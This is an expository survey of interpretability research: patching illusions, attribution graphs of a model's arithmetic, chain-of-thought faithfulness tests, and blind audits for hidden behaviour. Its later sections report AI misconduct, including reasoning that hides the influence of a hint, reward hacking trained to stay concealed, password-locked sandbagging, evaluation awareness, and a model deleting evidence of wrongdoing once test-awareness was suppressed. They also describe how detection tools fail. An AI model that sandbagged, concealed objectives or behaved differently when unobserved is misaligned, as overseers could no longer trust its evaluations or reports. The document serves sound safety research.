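Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can mislead even with a single linear direction. Suppose a network's internal state is two numbers, (f, 0), where f is a feature of the input, and the output is the second number. The output is then 0 whatever f is.

Now run the network on an input with f = 0, and patch in the diagonal direction from an input with f = 1. A state's position along the diagonal is the average of its two numbers, which is 0.5 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 0). The patch moves the state (0, 0) along the diagonal until its average is 0.5:

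(0, 0) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5)

The output changes from 0 to 0.5, as if the diagonal carried f to the output. But patching either number alone has no effect. The first number varies with f but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, meaning it stays the same for all normal inputs. The diagonal combines the two, so patching along it lets a difference in the disconnected number change the dormant one.

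Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the same naming task. The task requires information about which of the two names comes first. Wang and colleagues had found that the multilayer perceptron in one of the middle layers did not contribute significantly, but distributed alignment search still found a direction there that seemed to carry this information. At least three quarters of the dimensions of that component's internal activations have no effect on its output, so many disconnected directions are available to the search.

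They measured what share of the correct name's lead over the wrong one a patch removed. At 100%, the average lead is gone.

| Activations patched | Share of lead removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole multilayer perceptron | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

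Most of the perceptron direction's effect depended on a part of that direction that cannot normally affect the output. The direction in the residual stream passed a similar check, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful. They therefore do not reject patching along directions in general, but they recommend looking for more evidence than a change in the output.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this check can also reject a correct explanation. They use an example from Makelov and colleagues, a network that turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number clearly carries the signal. If x is 1 and a researcher patches in the third number from an input of 5, the output becomes 5.

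To apply the check, split the direction of the third number into a part that cannot affect the output and a remainder:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part has no effect because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so four fifths of the effect disappears. By this standard, even the third number would count as an illusion.

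Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they count as finding nothing. They show that a patch could halve the right name's lead by lowering its probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only return the answer it was trained to return, and that researchers should train on many examples and test on different ones.

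Both sides agree that the effect occurs but disagree about what to call it. Wu and colleagues consider it a fact about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their three-number example, because rotating the internal state would swap the roles of the directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

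Méloux and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. The diagonal in the two-number network is useful to an engineer who wants to control the output by intervening. But it is misleading for a claim about reliability, because such a claim concerns normal operation, in which f never affects the output.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range, which is harmless in some cases and misleading in others. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a way to test methods for detecting the misleading cases. Researchers give real models extra pathways that have no effect on the test prompts, so they know in advance which interventions are misleading.

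### Whether reliability needs a unique explanation

An engineer can check that an XOR network is correct on its four noiseless inputs by running all four, without knowing which of the 45,500 explanations is true. Likewise, if two rival explanations each lead to a valid compact proof that a network is at least 95% accurate, either proof is enough to establish that bound for the inputs it covers.

Rivals become a problem when someone uses an explanation to predict what will happen under new conditions. Hadad and colleagues give an example that shows this well, although they use it to make a point about search methods. A network computes

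ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

A circuit with only the first ReLU gives the right output for every x from 0 to 1, and so does a circuit with only the final x. A verifier could prove this for the whole range. Below 0, only the circuit with the final x still matches the network. At x = −2, for example, both output −2, while the ReLU circuit outputs 0.

New conditions can also include changes to the network. When an engineer removes neuron Q from the XOR network to save computation, the output should still work if it is computed as "not P" but fail if it is copied from Q.

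Some claims about mechanisms also require ruling out rivals. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that a single example is enough to show that some circuit of a given size suffices. Showing that no smaller circuit suffices requires ruling out every smaller one. Likewise, finding one good circuit without a certain shortcut does not show that the network never uses that shortcut, because it does not exclude another circuit that does.

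### Choosing between rivals

One remedy is to limit the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no agreed way to do so. An untrained network with random weights can serve as a control. If the same kind of map matches the algorithm to that network just as well, the score is not evidence about what the trained network learned.

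*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, more flexible maps let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps limited to rotations can instead miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way.

Another remedy, which Wu and colleagues recommend, is to test explanations on new interventions. These should differ from the old ones in ways that matter to the explanation. Sutter and colleagues' maps passed a test on new sentences but failed one on new names, although the proposed algorithm should work for any name. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring causal evidence that the parts of the network an explanation leaves out can be ignored.

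If several explanations survive, researchers can compare their general qualities. *Evaluating Explanations* takes a list of these from the philosophy of science and defines several of them mathematically:

- **Precision** is how narrowly an explanation limits what researchers should observe. The measure is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, assuming that it is true. An explanation that leaves two outcomes equally likely scores −1 bit, while one that gives a single outcome a probability of 99% scores about −0.08.
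- **Unification** is how much an explanation connects separate observations. Suppose that it implies that two outputs always match, but not whether both are 0 or both are 1. Each output alone has a probability of 1/2, so two unrelated outputs would have a joint probability of 1/4. The explanation gives each matching pair a probability of 1/2, which is twice as high, so it scores 1 bit.
- **Simplicity** can mean the number of parts, the length of the description or the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. These measures can rank the same explanations differently.
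- **Being hard to vary** means that no small change to the explanation improves the balance between its fit to the data and its complexity.

The alignment maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem could be penalized for their complexity. If an explanation's length includes its alignment map, an explanation whose map amounts to a lookup table for every input would be extremely long. Researchers have tried similar penalties on probes, small models trained to read information from a network's activations, but Sutter and colleagues report that those researchers never settled how to balance accuracy against complexity.

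Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle which explanation is right. In their experiments it did not single out one explanation, and they see no good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron. "Not P" and "Q" are about equally simple and make the same predictions for all four inputs. Only an intervention that changes one neuron without the other could distinguish them, and it would put the network in a state that none of the four inputs produces.

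## Arithmetic in a language model: stated method and computed method

A user can ask a language model how it got an answer, and its reply is another candidate explanation alongside those that researchers propose. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

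But when Lindsey and colleagues traced the activations that led to the answer, they found a different method.

### A rough sum and a last digit

The network works on the problem along separate paths at the same time. On one path, it combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gets a sum near 92. On another, it combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gets a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

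The estimate can be rough because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. If it is within 4 of the true sum, the closest number with the right last digit is the true sum. This account is simplified, because the network scores many possible answers and combines the scores. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), also distinguishes a third path of medium precision.

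The model's own account was partly right. The network does look up 6 + 9, much as people who have memorised their addition tables do. But it gets the 9 in 95 from an estimate of the sum's size, which it makes without first adding the last digits, whereas in school addition the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones.

Lindsey and colleagues first found these paths using a prompt that contained only a sum. They then traced how the model produced the answer 95 in the conversation where they had asked for its method, and found the same steps. They suggest that the model's stated method differs from its computed one because it learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training adjusts its weights directly to produce correct sums.

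### Why the network needs a lookup step

There are only 10,000 addition problems with two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could run all of them. For each part of the computation, they plotted which pairs of numbers activated it. Each plot completely describes when that part is active on these inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues used the plots to correct some of their earlier conclusions. From samples of ordinary text, they had thought that one unit responded to any sum ending in 5. It actually responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The problem 7 + 8 distinguishes the two interpretations, because its sum ends in 5 but it should not activate a unit that responds only to 6 and 9.

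They also explain why the network needs such a specific step. Suppose that a unit receives a contribution u(a) from the first digit and v(b) from the second, and activates when the total exceeds a positive threshold. To detect every sum ending in 5, it would have to activate for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. But

[u(6) + v(9)] + [u(7) + v(8)] = [u(6) + v(8)] + [u(7) + v(9)]

If both totals on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. The unit would therefore also activate for 6 + 8 = 14 or 7 + 9 = 16, neither of which ends in 5. No choice of weights avoids this, so a network built from such units needs an intermediate step, such as recognising 6 and 9 together.

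The step for 6 and 9 is also active in text with no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where the next number was 45, the end of a period of about 39 minutes that began at minute 6. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this step with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The explanation therefore held for an input very unlike the original problem, though the researchers found that input by searching for text that activated the step.

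### Building the graph

The paths are hard to see in the network's own neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a replacement model, which substitutes units called features for the multilayer perceptrons. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "ends in 6", and few are active at once. In the largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features were active for an average token.

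An attribution graph is a diagram of how these features influence one another and the output for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Train the features to reproduce the outputs of the original perceptrons, with a penalty for having many features active at once.
2. Run the original network on the chosen prompt and fix the attention weights at the values it produces.
3. Add an error term wherever the features' output differs from that of the original perceptron.
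4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. With attention fixed, the contributions add up. A feature that receives 3 from one source, −1 from another and 0.5 from an error term has a total input of 2.5.
5. Remove everything with little influence on the answer, then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

After the third step, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original network for that prompt. The error terms make up any difference, so this match is not evidence for the explanation. If a perceptron outputs 10 and the features account for 8, the error term is 2. If the features account for only 3, the error term is 7 and the match is still exact.

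Without the correction, the replacement matches the original model much less closely. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 18-layer research model, using text where that model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement chose the same token half the time.

### What the graph leaves out

Error terms influence later features, but the graph does not show what produced them, and nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. They could not trace what had led to the refusal because almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term. The features had been learned from more ordinary text. A graph is therefore likely to be least informative for unusual inputs, which are also the inputs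 a test suite is most likely to miss.

Fixing the attention weights leaves another gap, because the graph then shows what information moved between words but not why. When the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph showed that it answered B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year.

The graph also includes only active features, so, like any record of activations, it can miss a dormant branch. It omits even a feature that matters because something else suppresses it, unless a researcher adds that feature.

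Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they call a biased sample, and say that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The addition study therefore shows that a stated method can differ from the computed one, but not how often this happens.

### Testing the graph on the original network

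Since a graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original network. To test it, researchers change the activations in the original network that correspond to a feature and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

In one of their clearest tests, Lindsey and colleagues gave the network the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to the graph, the network went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the output changed to Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step method.

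For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. This suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the rough sum mostly intact. The answer became 98, as if the network had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Reversing the features for 9 should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the output was 91. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from such outputs. When they instead suppressed the features for the numbers' approximate sizes, the rough sum weakened and the last-digit path was unaffected.

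The changed answers alone do not rule out carrying, because school addition also carries a 1 in 39 + 59 = 98 and in 36 + 55 = 91. The stronger evidence is that each path persisted when the other was suppressed. A sharper test would replace the last-digit path's signal for the 9 in 59 with the signal for a 0. School addition would then give 86, because 6 + 0 produces no carry, while separate paths should give 96, the closest number to 92 that ends in 6.

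For many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues removed the first feature and measured the effect on the second. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers, much like the small errors that ruined some of the compact proofs.

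The method holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer match the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues also usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Reasoning written before the answer

The model explained 36 + 59 after giving its answer, so the explanation cannot have caused that answer. Models often write out steps before answering, called chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps can affect the answer, but whether they did in a particular case needs checking.

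Written reasoning can fail as an explanation in two ways. Suppose a user says the answer to a multiple-choice question is probably B, and the model lists two reasons for B and chooses it. If the reasons led to the choice but the user's remark also contributed, the explanation is incomplete. If the model would have chosen B whatever reasons it had written, the reasons did not cause the answer.

To find out whether the steps matter, researchers edit them and let the model continue. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes three such edits, which earlier researchers had tried on Claude models. Take a model that has to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and writes 5 + 9 = 14, then 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147:

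- **Cutting the steps short.** The researcher deletes everything after 5 + 9 = 14 and asks for the answer. If it is still 147, the model did not need to write the later steps.
- **Inserting a mistake.** The researcher changes 21 to 22. If the answer becomes 7 × 22 = 154, the model is using the written number.
- **Paraphrasing.** The researcher rewords the steps without changing their meaning. If the answer changes, it depended on something other than the stated reasoning.

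*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) attributes experiments of this kind to Lanham and colleagues (2023), who found that models can still reach the correct answer after such cuts and mistakes. This result is hard to interpret because a model that answers 147 after reading 22 may never have used the step, or may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction. The step may also have caused the answer in the original run even if the network can produce the same answer without it. Similarly, GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy a name when the usual heads are missing. The same paper cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) that existing tests of faithfulness measure whether outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally.

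### Hints and backward reasoning

Hint experiments test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. A researcher asks the model the same questions with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, then measures how often the written reasoning mentions the hint in cases where it changed the answer. If the hint changed 200 answers and the reasoning mentioned it in 60 of those cases, the rate would be 30%. Because models often vary from run to run, some answers would have changed even without the hint, so the researcher has to estimate how many and allow for them.

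According to *Lie to Me*, one such study compared ordinary models with three reasoning models trained to write long chains of thought (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1). The reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but the study used only one collection of exam questions and only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

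Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply the result by 5, with and without a hint, and used attribution graphs to examine how it did so. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. Without a hint, it claimed to use a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the number it gave was probably a guess, though the researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method failed to detect.

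They then told the model that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed the network working backwards from that answer. It combined the suggested 4 with the coming multiplication by 5 to get 4/5 = 0.8, and wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, the output moved away from 0.8. With other suggested answers, the model's written steps consistently led to the suggested answer. In a comparison problem, where the model could calculate the square root of 0.64, it found the correct root regardless of the hint.

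Someone who checked only the written step could easily have missed this, since the true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. A test that edited the steps might also have missed it, because the model may have multiplied the written 0.8 by 5 to get its final answer. In that case the written step did cause the answer, but the model got the 0.8 from the hint rather than from the calculation the step appeared to report.

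The researchers acknowledge that they knew what to look for in this example, which an auditor often would not. Because their graph treats attention as fixed, it also failed to explain why the network attended to the hint.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on standard questions and looked for inconsistencies. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether building A is taller than building B and when asked whether B is taller than A, giving a different argument each time. A single contradiction could be an ordinary mistake, so a pattern of them is better evidence of unfaithfulness. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

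*Lie to Me* also describes research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone who reads the written steps can detect what matters about the model's behaviour. Every written step in a calculation may be genuine, but if the text omits that the user suggested the answer, a reader cannot detect the suggestion's influence. Monitorability differed sharply between families of models, so a good result for one family is weak evidence about another.

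The faithfulness of a single model's written reasoning also varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. A company that tests faithfulness on exam questions would therefore need to test it again on the work its model does.

### Recognising faulty steps from their graphs

Some researchers have begun to examine the computation behind each reasoning step because of evidence that written reasoning is unreliable, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) tested whether a program could recognise a faulty step from its attribution graph without a person interpreting the graph.

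Researchers replaced the multilayer perceptrons of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B with more interpretable features and built a graph for each written step. They summarised each graph as numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on these numbers to separate correct steps from incorrect ones. For arithmetic and Boolean logic, a program could check each step exactly. For GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, a larger language model labelled the steps and the researchers reviewed many of its labels.

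The table gives the chance, in percent, that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would give 50.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on Boolean logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
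| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The graphs contain information about errors that the simpler methods missed, but most of it applies to only one kind of task. A classifier trained on word problems did worse than guessing on Boolean logic. Training on all three tasks gave a usable classifier for each, but this would not help with a task left out of training.

Even a fairly high score can have little practical use when errors are rare. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were incorrect, or 200 in 100,000. To catch 95% of them, the classifier would also flag 79% of the correct steps. Only 190 of the roughly 79,200 flagged steps would be incorrect, so a flagged step would be hardly more likely to be wrong than one picked at random. Zhao and colleagues do not propose the method as a practical checker, partly because it takes too much computation.

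The researchers looked for the causes of the model's errors. In the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14 but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, multiplying before it had added the second 7. The classifier flagged this step, and in the graph the researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough.

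These two corrections support a causal link in those cases, but they cannot show that most of the patterns the classifier learned cause errors. The classifier also does not test whether a written step faithfully reports what the network computed. The step 7 × 14 = 98 was wrong because it came at the wrong point in the calculation. The equation itself is true, and the network may well have computed exactly that, in which case the step faithfully reported a bad method.

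### Words the network is ready to output

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method for reading concepts that a model could put into words but has not yet written. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes its title from a neuroscience theory that people can report and reason with whatever enters a shared workspace in the brain, but cannot access most other processing. The paper looks for something with a similar function in language models and takes no position on whether they have subjective experience.

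The method, called the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of small changes. Researchers calculate how a slight change to the activations in one layer would alter the final layer's activations, at the same word and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 varied texts:

J = E[∂(final activations) / ∂(activations in this layer)]

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the network's last step, which turns activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation generally makes the network more likely to output. Because J is an average, it leaves out uses of the activation that are specific to one sentence.

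In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As the model copied the sentence, the lens showed words such as "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

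### Evidence that the words matter

A readout could accompany the computation without being part of it, so the researchers also intervened. They told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer", and the model named soccer. When they swapped the soccer direction with the rugby direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model named rugby. They repeated this for 14 categories, choosing replacements that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the replacement moved into the five most likely.

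The lens selects directions by their effect on later output, which makes this result less surprising. The researchers therefore also split the model's full internal representation of each concept into two parts. One part consisted of at most 16 lens directions and accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation, and the other part was everything else. They scaled both parts to the same strength and repeated the swaps. Swapping the lens part moved the replacement into the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

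The remainder might still have had an effect by causing later layers to recreate the lens part. To test this, the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values throughout the network, and the remainder's effect fell to zero. The model's report therefore depended on the lens part. However, the comparison favours that part by design, because the method selected it for its effect on output.

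The results of an experiment with implanted concepts are harder to attribute to this selection. The researchers told the model that a thought might have been placed in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the direction for lightning while the model was reading the question, it later reported lightning, but only when its reply had to name the thought, rather than at the first opportunity.

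These interventions support a causal account of what the model reports, but they do not establish that a report matches the method behind an answer. The lens directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in activations, and the basic version of the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. The addition study came before the lens, so it does not show whether these directions capture the rough sum and the last digit.

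Another experiment in the paper shows that a network can use information that does not appear in the readout. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked what part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared in the readout as the model processed the passage. When they asked only for the next word, no such words appeared, but the model still chose an adjective, "unacceptable".

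## Audits of models that may recognise a test

The researchers in the addition study knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, but an auditor of a language model usually has to find out first whether the model has any hidden behaviour. To measure how well auditors do this, researchers hold blind audits, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

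*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the trainers wanted, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams still found it. The audit did not include harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it gives little evidence of how often the teams would have flagged a model with no hidden objective.

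### Two underperforming models and three decoys

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, added such decoys. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise about sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities in tests. Sandbagging matters because developers rely on tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

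A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated a much weaker model unless the input contained a password. The red team could use the password to prove that the ability was still there. Cedar underperformed on many tests, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises. Oak's password was a formatting detail, a list of available tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

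The other three models were harmless. Baobab used too many double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing. The red team had trained these habits into Baobab and Maple to cause false alarms, and gave Oak the same double negatives as Baobab.

A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to examine the models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and inspecting activations. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. For each model, they estimated the probability that it was sandbagging:

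| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | underperforms on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | harmless | 95% | 95% |

The rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a harmless one, which probably led the team to exaggerate. By this standard, they were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. Even their correct verdict on Oak rested partly on a mistake, since they were more suspicious of its results on a reasoning test, where it was not underperforming, than of its results on the hacking exercises.

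Prompting misled the auditors most. They expected a sandbagging model to improve sharply under the right prompt, but some harmless models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes in response to prompts unrelated to the task.

The most accurate evidence in the first phase came from activations. The blue team trained probes to distinguish a model told to play an honest character from one told to play a dishonest one. Cedar's probe scores for deception were high on many tests. After the game, the researchers found lower scores when they supplied the password.

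The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them, and had some reason for this distrust. Double negatives triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak, and Maple looked suspicious because the team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations. One probe did not work at all on Oak, which the team discovered when they told Oak to underperform and the probe's score did not rise. Any auditor could run this check before relying on a detector.

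In the second phase, the blue team trained models on a single correct solution to a test question, though they had no time to train Yew. They expected one example to restore an ability a model already had but to teach a harmless model little. Cedar's accuracy rose sharply on many tests, which revealed its underperformance. The same training would have raised Oak's accuracy on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it. The training also raised the harmless Baobab's accuracy on a science exam by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training for removing underperformance but are more cautious about using it for detection.

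They state that one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. In each phase of the main game, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models. The usual 95% interval for the detection rate in either phase runs from about 1% to 99%.

### Internal and behavioural tools compared

Measuring a detection rate takes many more models and audits than people have time for. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. The more effective method also penalised confessions directly.

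The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Some of the overall results were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Evidence it gives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | behaviour | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, without a chat format | behaviour | 58.0% |
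| The model writes the user's next message | behaviour | 53.2% |
| The auditor chooses the first words of the reply | behaviour | 51.6% |
| Changes to activations meant to make replies more honest | behaviour after an internal change | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

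Internal tools helped with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the average success rate was 46.9% with an internal tool and 40.2% with chat alone. On models with the stronger training, internal tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 points. The hardest models had the stronger training and had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the average success rate on them across all tools was 22.2%.

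One of the internal tools was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into features like those in the attribution graphs. In models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. These features suggested a hypothesis, which the agent confirmed by asking ordinary questions about AI policy until the bias appeared in the answers. On one of these models, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and 1 of 16 without it. With either of two behavioural tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

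The agent did not always form the right hypothesis from a useful clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The tool showed features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

These success rates do not measure false alarms. All 56 models have an implanted behaviour, and a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. An auditor deciding whether an unknown model is safe would also need to know how often the agent produces convincing reports of bad behaviour for models with no implanted behaviour.

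In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied when internal tools tell an auditor more than asking the model would. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed attributes. Some models were also trained to state their real rule, some to state a false one and some to give no reason. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

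Asking the model for its reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool when the stated reasons were true. When they were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each attribute influences the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Neither sparse autoencoders nor circuit tracing (the method behind the graphs of 36 + 59) reliably helped. According to Zhong and colleagues, both mostly reflected which attributes and values were in the prompt rather than which ones determined the decision.

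They also proved a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the mutual information between the tool's output and the model's decision, given everything the auditor already knows. A gain of 5 points requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 in natural units. If the tool only repeats the model's earlier output, both I and the gain are zero.

### Finding and suppressing "this is a test"

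In these exercises, a tester who found the right question could see the hidden behaviour. That may not be possible when a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), because Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that more tests of the same kind may not help.

This became a practical problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness. Anthropic describes an attempt to measure this effect by changing the model's activations in its system card, a developer's published report on its tests of a model.

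The first task was to find directions in the activations that might represent a test. The researchers used two main sources:

- **Pairs of prompts.** One prompt says that the assistant is undergoing testing, and the other says that it is talking to a user. Subtracting the activations for the second from those for the first gives a direction. The researchers made four directions from pairs like this.
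- **Features from a sparse autoencoder.** They chose ten, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these had become more active over the course of training when the model faced scenarios that test for misbehaviour.

The researchers suppressed a direction by subtracting a multiple of it from the activations at every token. Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 1) for the prompt about testing and (1, 1) for the other prompt. The direction is the difference, (2, 0), and subtracting half of it changes an activation of (5, 4) to (4, 4). Subtracting too little has no visible effect and subtracting too much makes the output incoherent, so the researchers found a usable multiple by trial and error.

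They then ran scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. In one, the assistant has been sharing its company's techniques with students, and a maintenance window allows it to delete the evidence without leaving a record. Normally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. After the researchers suppressed the direction for testing, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The overall results were:

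| Scenarios | Model mentions a test, normally | Misbehaves, normally | Misbehaves, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for misconduct (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

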